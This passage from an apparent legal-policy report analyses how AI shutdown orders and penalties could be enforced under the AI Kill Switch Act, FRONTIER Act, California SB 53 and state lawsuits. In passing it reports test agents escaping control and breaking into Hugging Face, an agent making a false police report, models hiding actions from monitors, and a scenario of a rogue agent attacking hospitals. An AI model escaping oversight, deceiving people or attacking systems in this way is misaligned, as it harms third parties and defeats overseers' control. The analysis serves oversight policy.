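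Late payment by itself weakens a fine only a little. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, a $20 million fine due in a year costs it about $18 million today. Delay has a bigger effect by lowering q, because a year gives the company time to negotiate a settlement, persuade a new administration to drop the case or win in court, where it might argue that the Constitution doesn't let an agency impose such a fine by itself. A company with a strong case against the order, as Anthropic had in June, could reasonably put q well below a half. If q is 40%, a $20 million fine deters the company no more than an $8 million fine it was certain to pay.

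### The 30-day cure period

The AI Kill Switch Act's cure period excuses trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects in time. This makes sense for a fault found during a drill, but it is risky in an emergency because the clause applies to the whole section of the law, including the duties that follow an emergency order.

Suppose the government orders a shutdown on March 1, but the stop command fails to reach some of the servers. The company calls this a technical defect and repairs it on March 30. Without the cure clause, it would owe up to $580 million for those 29 days, at $20 million a day. With the clause, it might owe nothing, even though the model ran for almost a month after the order.

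The government would have a good answer in many cases. The clause covers only a defect "that results in a violation", and a company with a broken stop command can often stop the model another way, such as by cutting power to the servers. If it could have done so and chose not to, the violation resulted from that choice. But arguing this would take time. During the 30 days, the company could also tell a court that no violation existed yet, which might slow a request for an injunction.

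The clause also gives companies a reason not to look for faults. The 30 days begin at "discovery", and the bill doesn't specify who must discover the fault. A company that never tests its switch could leave a fault in place for a year, find it only when an order arrives and still have 30 days to fix it.

There is still a strong case for some leniency. A hosted model runs on thousands of machines in many places, and even a careful company will sometimes find that a command doesn't reach all of them. If every fault cost $2 million a day from the moment it appeared, engineers would have a reason to run fewer drills and managers to hide the results. The Secretary could already charge nothing for an honest mistake, since both fines are maximums and good faith counts in the company's favor. But a company on bad terms with the administration, as Anthropic was in June, would not want to depend on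 an official's discretion, so a written rule granting leniency would give it a stronger reason to be open about faults.

Congress could keep most of this benefit by limiting the cure period to faults that a company finds before any order arrives and reports promptly to CISA. The fault behind Corvane's failed drill in January would qualify if the company told CISA about it and repaired it within a month. Once an order was in force, a company with a broken switch would have to use any cruder method it still had, and the Secretary could still reduce the fine if the company had honestly tried to comply. The FRONTIER Act is closer to this approach, because a developer's chance to fix the problem normally comes before the order, and no clause erases a violation afterward.

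### Should the cap be fixed or tied to revenue?

With a fixed cap, companies and their investors know the worst case in advance, and officials can work out the maximum without arguing over a company's accounts. A fixed amount is also easier to defend in court than one that could run to billions of dollars a week. The best argument for a modest cap is that the government may be wrong. If the fine is so large that no company can risk refusing, companies will obey a mistaken or politically motivated order just as surely as a sound one, and their only protection will be a quick and fair review.

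That argument doesn't justify setting the cap at $20 million, however, because that amount puts the most pressure on the companies least able to resist a bad order. After 25 days, a company at the revenue threshold would owe a full year's revenue from the technology, while Anthropic would owe about two days' revenue.

Congress could set the maximum penalty at $20 million a day or twice the restricted model's average daily revenue, whichever is greater. Export law already uses a similar formula, under which civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. In the example where the model brings in $89 million a day, the maximum would be about $178 million a day. Obeying would cost Anthropic $44 million a day, so refusing would be cheaper only if the company saw less than a 25% chance of having to pay the maximum.

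The main practical objection is that one subscription often covers several models, so a company could assign revenue to whichever model suited it. But the AI Kill Switch Act already requires counting the revenue from a covered technology, because a company isn't covered until that revenue reaches $500 million. Officials could use the same accounts and divide subscription income among the models according to how much customers use each one. The fixed amount would still be necessary for a new model with little revenue, though it could be lower than $20 million. Even $5 million a day would be more than three times the daily revenue of a company at the threshold.

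## What can an attorney general's lawsuit achieve that a regulator's fine cannot?

A lawsuit can produce a court order to switch off a model, sometimes within a day, and a federal judge can keep increasing the penalties for disobeying it until the company complies. A regulator can fine a company only as much as its statute allows, and under the AI Kill Switch Act it would have to hold a hearing first. A lawsuit can also stop a violation before it happens, or change how a company tests its models for years afterward. But lawsuits are often slow, and the fines state courts can impose may be much smaller than those in federal court. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, almost four months after the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

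The US Attorney General runs the Justice Department and answers to the president. Each state has its own attorney general, and voters elect 43 of the 50. Federal and state attorneys general can both sue a company, but only a judge can issue an injunction.

### From complaint to contempt

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which states what the defendant allegedly did, which laws it allegedly broke and what the attorney general wants the court to do. If the danger is urgent, the attorney general can ask for a temporary restraining order the same day. A federal judge can grant one within hours, without hearing from the company, if sworn evidence shows that serious and irreparable harm would occur before the company could respond. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once.

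The next step is a preliminary injunction, which can stay in force until the case ends. The company must get notice, and a hearing usually follows within days or weeks. The government has to show that it will probably win, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that this harm outweighs the harm the order would do to the company, and that the order serves the public interest. A permanent injunction requires winning the case, which can take years.

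In 1979 a federal judge issued a temporary restraining order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and granted a preliminary injunction 17 days later. The government dropped the case that September after other publications printed similar information. The courts acted quickly enough, but stopping one source did little good once the knowledge was available elsewhere. Anthropic made the same argument about Fable 5.

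Federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do. A judge could therefore turn the AI Kill Switch Act's vague phrase "as soon as practicable" into a specific deadline, such as ending inference on every copy of a model by 6 p.m. The injunction would also bind anyone who knew of it and actively helped the company break it, such as a cloud provider. If the company still refused, the judge could appoint someone else to switch off the model at the company's expense, which a regulator cannot do through a fine.

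The Supreme Court explained in 1947 that a federal judge who fines a company for contempt to make it obey should consider its financial resources, so a richer company can face a larger fine. In 2023, a judge in Washington threatened to fine Twitter $50,000 a day, doubling daily, if it did not comply with a search warrant for records from Donald Trump's account. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000. If it had kept refusing, the fine for the fourteenth day alone would have been about $410 million, nearly twice what Anthropic now takes in per day. A judge dealing with a dangerous model could set a much higher starting fine.

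A company also takes a bigger risk by defying an injunction it believes is wrong. If a higher court overturns the injunction, any fines meant to force obedience are usually cancelled too, but a federal court can still convict the company of criminal contempt for having disobeyed. The safe course is to obey while appealing, or to ask for a stay.

### Why some contempt fines need a jury

*International Union, United Mine Workers of America v. Bagwell* (1994) limits how judges can use these fines. During a coal strike in Virginia, a state judge ordered the miners' union to stop blocking roads, throwing objects and committing other unlawful acts. The judge warned that the court would fine the union $100,000 for each violent violation and $20,000 for each nonviolent one. Over several hearings, the judge then found more than 400 violations and imposed over $64 million in fines, most of it payable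 to the state and two counties.

The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the $52 million in fines still in dispute. It concluded that they were criminal punishment, even though the judge had called them civil, so the union was entitled to a jury trial and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court reasoned that the fines did not compensate anyone and that the union could not avoid them once it had committed a violation. They also punished a wide range of conduct outside the courtroom under a complicated injunction.

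The Court distinguished the union's fines from a daily fine for failing to carry out a specific act, which ends as soon as the defendant obeys. A judge could therefore fine a company for each day it failed to obey an order to switch off a model, without holding a criminal trial.

An order to test models safely from now on would be much more like the order in the coal strike. Suppose a judge forbade OpenAI to let its test agents reach the internet, and some reached it anyway. OpenAI could not undo that by obeying later, so a large fine for the violation would probably require a jury. The judge could reduce this problem by ordering concrete steps, such as installing a control that halts any test run that reaches the internet, and charging a daily fine until the control works. That daily fine would be civil, as would money to compensate victims.

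### Who can sue under each text

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who can sue | What the suit can seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, not passed | US Attorney General, on referral from Homeland Security | "Appropriate relief", even before a violation |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, not passed | US Attorney General; participating state attorneys general for reporting and audit duties | Daily penalties; for emergency orders, a court order to comply |
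| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Federal and state attorneys general | Penalties for breaking transparency and reporting rules |
| California SB 53 | In force | California attorney general only | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, signed in December 2025 | New York attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| California Unfair Competition Law | In force | California attorney general, among others | Injunction, restitution and up to $2,500 per violation |

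Under the AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security could refer a case if the Secretary believed that a violation "has occurred, is occurring, or is about to occur". A regulator can impose a fine only after a violation, so being able to sue earlier is an advantage. If officials learned that Corvane, the invented freight company, planned to delete its model's records after receiving a shutdown order, the US Attorney General could ask a judge the same day to forbid it.

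However, the clause covers only violations of the bill's own rules, and a model may be about to cause serious harm even if its developer is following all of them. So Homeland Security could not use the clause to get around the requirement that a covered incident occur before it orders a shutdown.

The phrase "appropriate relief" also leaves the government with a lot to prove. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a labor agency had to meet the usual test for a preliminary injunction because Congress had not clearly replaced it. A judge would probably apply the same test under the AI Kill Switch Act. A company could dispute whether another week of running its model would cause irreparable harm. Such harm may be hard to show if the covered incident was a model hiding a few actions from its monitors. If Lieu and Moran reintroduce their bill, they should copy the FRONTIER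 Act's clause that waives proof of irreparable harm.

The referral also adds a second decision-maker. The bill doesn't require Homeland Security to refer a case or the Attorney General to accept one. The Justice Department might notice that an order was badly reasoned and decline to defend it in court, but this safeguard is limited because the same president appoints the heads of both departments.

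SB 53 gives California's attorney general a narrower role. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets a penalty for a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety plan. The amount depends on the violation's severity. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new* (2026) reports that a watchdog group claimed in February that OpenAI had violated the law, which the company disputes. The group could not sue for the penalty because only the attorney general can.

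SB 53 provides injunctions only for whistleblowers. An employee who suffers retaliation can get one by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and it stays in force during an appeal. An engineer fired for warning about a model might therefore get a court order more easily than the state could get one over the model. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact, so the attorney general can still try to get an injunction under other California laws.

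New York's legislature passed maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million. The state's attorney general can also seek an injunction under an older statute that prohibits repeated fraud or illegality in business.

The FRONTIER Act would let states help enforce its reporting and audit duties but not its emergency orders. This division makes sense because 50 state officials with different views of a model shouldn't all be asking judges to enforce the same federal shutdown order. But it would be useful to have more officials looking for hidden incidents, especially if a federal administration lost interest.

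### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced an investigation of the break-in in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. It filed its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC 47 days later in San Francisco Superior Court. The two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance.

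California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the law as intentionally broad. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by claiming publicly that it ran its experiments under strict control with constant oversight. According to the complaint, while it made these claims, OpenAI removed protections from experimental models, missed signs that agents had escaped and broke its own internal policies.

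A public nuisance interferes with rights a whole community shares, as when a factory fouls a river. The state argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone whose computers are connected to the internet. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from these experiments.

The second claim, for nuisance, is less certain. California courts have applied nuisance law to companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend it to opioid marketing. An agent attacking a stranger's servers looks more like a traditional nuisance than either, because the company's own activity crosses into someone else's property. OpenAI could argue that the attack is over and that a judge can end a nuisance only if it is continuing. The state's evidence of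 similar incidents is meant to answer that objection.

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because California courts can treat a violation of another law as an "unlawful" business practice. Most parts of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which didn't happen at Hugging Face. Its ban on misleading statements and its requirement that developers follow their published safety plans fit the allegations better. But the state would have to show that the broken "internal policies" were part of the published plan, or that the misleading statements concerned catastrophic risk, neither of which the Unfair Competition Law itself requires.

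Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the remedies: orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance, $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, repayment of improperly obtained money, and surrender of any profits from the violations. The total penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If the judge instead counted each of a million Californians who had read misleading safety claims, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. There is some precedent for a larger count. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, based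 on a count of individual deceptive communications.

Making a company surrender its profits would address a weakness of fixed fines by taking away what the company gained. But OpenAI never sold the prototype behind most of the attack, and it may have gained from looser testing by developing other models sooner. A court would struggle to estimate how much that was worth.

OpenAI says publicly that California has singled it out. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. Pusateri points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July and says the company will keep working with Bonta's office. The comparison with other labs is partly fair. Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic,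 Google, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI under the same law, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes a false report by an AI agent to Philadelphia police. But OpenAI can't answer the claim that it misled people about its own precautions by showing that other labs lose control of agents too.

The two cases also show what an attorney general adds to private lawsuits. Unlike private plaintiffs, the attorney general can collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law and can sue without showing a loss of money or property, which advocacy groups may find difficult to prove.

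As of early December, the state's case has barely begun, and no judge has ruled on the claims. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

### What a judge can do after the harm

An injunction or a shutdown order would have come too late to prevent the break-in, because nobody had told the attorney general about it. But if the state wins its suit, a judge could require OpenAI to isolate test agents better or accept outside monitoring of future tests. OpenAI might also agree to such terms in a settlement. A fine would let the company keep testing in the same way.

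California would have trouble enforcing such a judgment with money, though. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. Anthropic takes in that much in about two seconds, and it would matter little to a developer of OpenAI's size. The general fine for contempt is only $1,000. A judge can take more serious steps by jailing a person who refuses to do something in their power until they do it, or by appointing a receiver to take control of business property. Jail would probably worry an executive more than any of these fines, but judges are slow to use it.

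A lawsuit can also take many years. Santa Clara County started California's lead paint case in 2000, and it ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. A frontier model can be obsolete in a year, so a final judgment on OpenAI's 2026 testing could concern methods that nobody uses anymore. A preliminary injunction would be much more useful, and California courts make one somewhat easier for the government to get. If the government shows that it will probably win under a law that specifically allows injunctions, the courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

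### Evidence, expertise and elections

A lawsuit may do more good by exposing information than by imposing a penalty. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Now that it has sued, the state can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. OpenAI may have good reason to withhold some details, since a full description of an unfixed security flaw would help attackers. But a judge can seal the documents, so that risk doesn't justify withholding the whole list of incidents.

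The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security its own subpoena power, including for investigations that extend abroad where the law allows. The bill has no provision for companies that ignore a subpoena, so officials would probably still have to go to court to enforce one.

Attorneys general know how to question witnesses and trace misleading statements, but most of their lawyers have never run a frontier model, and neither have most judges. Their inexperience matters less in a case about whether OpenAI kept its promises than in an emergency hearing about whether a model is too dangerous to leave on. There, CISA or another technical agency should supply sworn evidence, which is a good reason to keep Homeland Security's referral in the AI Kill Switch Act. But a court that relies heavily on the agency's experts is a weaker check on the agency.

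State attorneys general are independent of the federal agencies and of each other, so their priorities vary widely. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, before the break-in. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing ChatGPT's risks, especially to children. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the suit names Altman personally, seeks up to $10,000 per violation, and blames the product for harms including suicide and mass shootings. A company could face two state suits in one year, and neither might address the danger that most worries federal officials.

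Elections can push attorneys general toward cases that attract attention, and a popular company with many local employees may get gentler treatment than an unpopular one. The timing of these two suits proves little about electoral motives, since Uthmeier sued five months before the November election and Bonta sued 13 days after it. Bonta may have had another reason to act firmly, because he had helped clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing POLITICO, reports that OpenAI signed a binding agreement with Bonta whose terms included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. That agreement was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

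## How can a company contest a shutdown order or a fine?

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider a shutdown order within 48 hours and a federal appeals court to review it within 60 days. The model would have to stay off in the meantime unless a court intervened. The Constitution generally allows this in an emergency, provided the company gets a real chance to object soon afterward. Fines are harder for the government, because a company can often insist on a jury trial before it pays.

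### A shutdown order, day by day

Suppose Homeland Security orders Corvane, the invented freight company, to switch off its booking model at 5 p.m. on Friday, March 5, 2027. The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives Corvane until 5 p.m. on Sunday to petition the Secretary, but filing the petition does not pause the order. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and a petition left unanswered counts as refused. Corvane has until May 4 to petition the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), which hears many challenges to federal agencies.

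The bill sets no deadline for the court. When TikTok challenged the law that required its Chinese owner to sell it, the D.C. Circuit expedited the case and still took 213 days. If Corvane earned $2 million a day from the model and its case took equally long, its losses would build up like this:

| Date | Day | What happens | Revenue lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, March 5 | 0 | The order takes effect | $0 |
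| Sunday, March 7 | 2 | Last chance to petition the Secretary | $4 million |
| Friday, March 12 | 7 | The Secretary's time to answer runs out; Corvane goes to court | $14 million |
| Tuesday, May 4 | 60 | Last day on which Corvane could have gone to court | $120 million |
| Monday, October 11 | 220 | The court rules | $440 million |

The 48-hour deadline is especially harsh because the Secretary doesn't have to give written reasons. Corvane's lawyers might spend that time guessing which incident prompted the order. The Secretary would also be reviewing their own decision, with no duty to hold a hearing or explain a refusal. Counting silence as a refusal stops the Secretary from holding up the process by never answering, but it also means that a petition can fail without anyone reading it.

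The appeal clause mentions only the company that received the order. A shipping firm that relied on Corvane's model would need some other legal basis to sue.

### Could a court suspend the order sooner?

A court could probably suspend the order during a challenge, because the bill rules out an automatic stay only for the petition to the Secretary. In *Scripps-Howard Radio v. FCC* (1942), the Supreme Court held that an appeals court can suspend an agency's order during a challenge even if the statute doesn't mention stays. The bill doesn't require a company to petition the Secretary before going to court, so Corvane could ask the D.C. Circuit for an emergency stay on Friday night. Judges can grant one within hours.

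Petitioning the Secretary first could delay Corvane's lawsuit, however, because the D.C. Circuit normally dismisses a case while the same company's request for reconsideration is pending at the agency. If Corvane petitioned on Sunday, it might have to wait until the following Friday to go to court. Under court rules, a company must also normally ask the agency for a stay before asking the court for one, but Corvane could do that in a short letter, and the court can excuse this step if there is no time.

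To get a stay, Corvane would have to pass much the same test as for a preliminary injunction. Lost revenue usually doesn't count as irreparable harm, because the winner of a lawsuit can often recover it. But Corvane probably couldn't recover its losses from the federal government, and some judges take that into account.

The public interest would be the hardest part. To grant a full stay, a judge would have to turn a model back on against the advice of the Secretary of Homeland Security after reading a few days' worth of papers, and most judges would want clear evidence of a mistake. Corvane might do better by asking for a partial stay. If the problem involved only the model's ability to make bookings by itself, the court could leave that feature off and let customers use the rest.

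Even so, this would improve on the June 2026 order, which came without a hearing. Congress has exempted the export control statute from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so Anthropic would have had fewer grounds to sue.

### Up to 45 days without a judge

The FRONTIER Act, also introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give companies a better hearing but slower access to a court. A company would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer, so the hearing would not be fully independent.

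No court could review or suspend the provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The only exception would be for a claim that the emergency power, or the Secretary's position or authority, violates the Constitution. A company that thought the Secretary had misread the evidence would have to wait for the final order.

If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse after 45 days without issuing a final one, the text gives a judge no later opportunity to decide whether the order was justified. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so they could have begun and ended within this period. The Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on essentially the same facts, which limits the harm, but the gap is still serious because 45 days is long enough to ruin a product launch. Congress could close the gap by letting the court review any provisional order that lasts more than a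 week.

A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have ten days to set a schedule. The court could suspend or overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The company could not ignore a final order and argue that it was invalid only after the government sued for penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't rule out that defense, so a company might try it, at the risk of owing fines for every day it had refused to comply.

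### When can officials act first and hear the company later?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, which usually means that the owner gets some kind of hearing first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped a man's disability benefits before holding a full hearing. The Supreme Court upheld the government's procedure and listed three factors to weigh: how much the person stands to lose; how likely a mistake is, and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk; and how much of a burden the safeguard would place on the government.

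A frontier developer can lose a great deal from a mistaken shutdown order, and mistakes are fairly likely because officials may have to interpret a model's strange behavior overnight. But if an AI agent is already breaking into hospital computer systems, waiting even two days for a hearing could do enormous harm.

The closest precedent concerns the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, which let federal inspectors stop a coal mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. A district judge in Virginia thought that stopping mining for 30 days without notice or a hearing denied due process, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus*. District courts in Virginia and Indiana then permanently blocked parts of the law (Environmental Law Reporter, 1981).

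In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Virginia ruling. It held that officials can take valuable property without a prior hearing if they must act quickly to protect public health and safety. The mining law also had safeguards that defined the danger fairly precisely and required an answer within five days when a mine owner asked for temporary relief. A stop order expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing.

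The AI Kill Switch Act copies the five-day answer but leaves out the hearing and the expiry date. Its triggers are also broader, since a model's pursuit of an unintended goal counts as a covered incident even if nobody is in danger. A court would probably uphold the emergency power itself, because many covered incidents would be real emergencies. The court would be more skeptical of an order based on a minor incident from months earlier, when officials had time to hear the company first.

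Courts can also add some of the missing safeguards. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a presidential order that forced a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The court held that, even in a national security case, due process entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. But the ruling came almost two years after the order. An AI company needs the evidence within days, so Congress should include this right in the bill.

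### Can Homeland Security fine a company without a jury?

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many federal civil cases over money. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that this right extended to a hedge fund manager whom the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined for fraud in a proceeding before its own judge. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the decision could endanger more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose fines.

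Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* showed how an agency can still take part in imposing fines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid, then argued that they should have had a jury. On June 4, 2026, the Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC.

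The Court reasoned that the FCC's order doesn't force anyone to pay. A company can ignore it, and the Justice Department then has five years to sue. In that lawsuit, a jury hears the case from the beginning and gives no weight to the FCC's findings. In the meantime, the company owes no interest, and the FCC cannot use the unpaid order against it. The SEC, by contrast, could enforce its penalties immediately, for example by taking part of a person's wages.

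The AI Kill Switch Act is unclear about which system it would create. The Secretary "may assess" a fine after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but the bill doesn't specify whether the company must then pay or can demand a jury. If the assessment created a debt, the government could generally deduct it from money it owed the company under federal contracts. That would closely resemble the SEC's system. If the government instead had to sue and prove its case again to a jury, the fine would probably be constitutional. Judges prefer to read an unclear law in a way that keeps it valid, so they might read the Act as requiring a jury trial.

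The Secretary must consider a company's previous violations when setting a fine. If these included earlier fines that no jury had confirmed, an unpaid fine could make the next one larger. The FCC's statute, by contrast, forbids using an unresolved fine against a company. Homeland Security would have to let the company dispute the earlier violation again.

The department could also argue that the company has no right to a jury. In 1977 the Supreme Court let an agency fine employers under new workplace safety rules without a jury, because those duties had no equivalent in older judge-made law. A duty to switch off an AI model is just as new. But in *Jarkesy* the Court treated the punitive fine as the most important consideration and read the 1977 case narrowly, so Congress shouldn't rely on this argument.

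The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) describes several ways to write a legally safer law. Congress can copy the FCC's system, or let a company choose between an agency hearing and a federal court. It can also give the agency its own power to sue, so that a fine doesn't depend on the Justice Department's priorities. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of the problem by requiring the Attorney General to sue for the penalty. A jury could decide whether the company had violated the order, and under a 1987 precedent the judge could set the amount.

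A jury trial makes a fine slower and less certain. The Congressional Research Service says more companies may now refuse to pay the FCC and wait to see whether the Justice Department sues, and an AI developer could do the same. It could not use the right to a jury trial to delay the shutdown itself, though, because the Seventh Amendment generally doesn't apply to orders to stop doing something.

### When is a fine too large?

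The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveler had failed to declare $357,144 in cash before leaving the country, and the government tried to keep all of it. The Supreme Court ruled that forfeiting the full amount would be grossly disproportionate to the offense. The Court has never decided whether the ban on excessive fines protects corporations, but many lower courts have assumed or held that it does.

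A fine of $20 million a day would be easy to defend if a large developer had left a dangerous model running, because the offense is serious and the fine is a small share of the company's revenue. A company just above the bill's revenue threshold would have a better case against the fine, which would be many times its daily revenue. Its case would be stronger still if it had switched off the model promptly and only failed to save some records.

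It is less clear whether a court should judge each day's fine separately or look at the total. In 2019 the Colorado Supreme Court considered $841,200 in daily fines against a small hotel company that had gone years without workers' compensation insurance. It ruled that courts should decide whether each daily fine is excessive. Under that approach, a company that refused to comply for a long time could not escape the fines just because they had added up to a huge total. But federal courts do not have to follow the Colorado ruling.

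Penalties can be unconstitutional if they are so heavy that nobody dares to challenge the law in court. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), Minnesota had limited railroad rates and set penalties so severe that companies and their employees could not risk a test case. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional because it effectively denied them access to the courts.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994) shows the limits of that rule. A mining company objected that it would face daily fines if it disobeyed a federal instruction while disputing it. The Court accepted that the fines could become onerous but upheld the system because the company could get full judicial review before paying them.

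The AI Kill Switch Act would probably pass this test too, because a company could obey the order and go straight to the D.C. Circuit without risking a fine. Obeying might be very expensive, but *Ex parte Young* protects access to the courts and doesn't guarantee that a company can keep earning money while it sues.

In *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), the D.C. Circuit upheld a similar system for cleaning up toxic waste, under which a company that defied an order could owe $37,500 a day plus triple the government's cleanup costs. That law excuses a company that had "sufficient cause" to refuse. Such an excuse would be risky in a shutdown law, because a company could leave a dangerous model running whenever its lawyers found a plausible objection. A quick ruling on the objection would protect the company with less danger to everyone else.

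### Can one state stop a model that people use everywhere?

A company could raise most of these objections against a state order, since due process and the ban on excessive fines also apply to states. It could also argue that the state has no authority to stop the model. If California turns its November recommendations into law, the state's authority will probably be one of the first disputes.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause might leave a state shutdown power in place, but the bill would bar states from newly requiring developers to have outsiders verify how they manage catastrophic risks. California wants companies to have "verified" plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the bar seems to cover a requirement that such plans be verified. California might therefore keep the power to order a shutdown but lose its best way of checking beforehand that a company could carry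 one out.

The earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would instead have put a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). "Development" meant anything a developer did before deployment. A state could still have restricted a model already on the market, but California's proposed cap on models designing their own successors would probably have been invalid. The sponsors argued that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, so protection shouldn't depend on where a person lives.

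Neither text is law, and Congress has been slow to act on AI legislation. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over them, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Without a federal shutdown law, it has few grounds for claiming a conflict.

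The Constitution's Commerce Clause is a more serious obstacle, because courts read it as limiting how far a state can interfere with business elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs. Under that ruling, a state law isn't invalid just because it affects companies elsewhere, so California could probably order a company to stop offering a dangerous model to Californians.

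An order to switch off the model for everyone would be harder to defend, because it would stop a server in Texas from answering a customer in Ohio. California would have a better argument than most states, since Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters there and a state can regulate what companies do within its borders. It could also argue that a ban on local use would not protect Californians, because an agent running in Texas can attack a hospital in Fresno. A judge might accept this argument if an attack were already under way, but probably not if the state had only a general worry about a model's abilities. A state law should therefore let officials order a local suspension first and require them to justify anything wider.

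### Speed against the risk of error and abuse

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) make a good case for speed in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*. They conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power quickly. Unless private companies acted voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court, which takes time. In one of their scenarios, an agent has broken into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and adapts faster than the people trying to stop it. A long hearing before the order would give that agent several more days.

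Officials can make mistakes or use the power against a company they dislike. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticizes Trump's June executive order on AI for relying on broad discretion and trying to avoid accountability in the courts. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness because, during the first week of an order, only the official who issued it has to consider the company's objection. A Secretary could time an order to disrupt a company's product launch or planned stock offering, and winning in court months later would not undo the damage.

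A rough calculation shows why officials should still be able to act first. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm that a shutdown would prevent each day, and C the daily cost of a needless shutdown. Acting immediately makes sense if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a needless shutdown costs the developer $44 million a day and its customers twice as much, for a total of $132 million. If a real attack would do $1 billion of damage a day, officials should order a shutdown once they think the chance of an attack is above about 12%. So they will often be right to order a shutdown that turns out to have been unnecessary.

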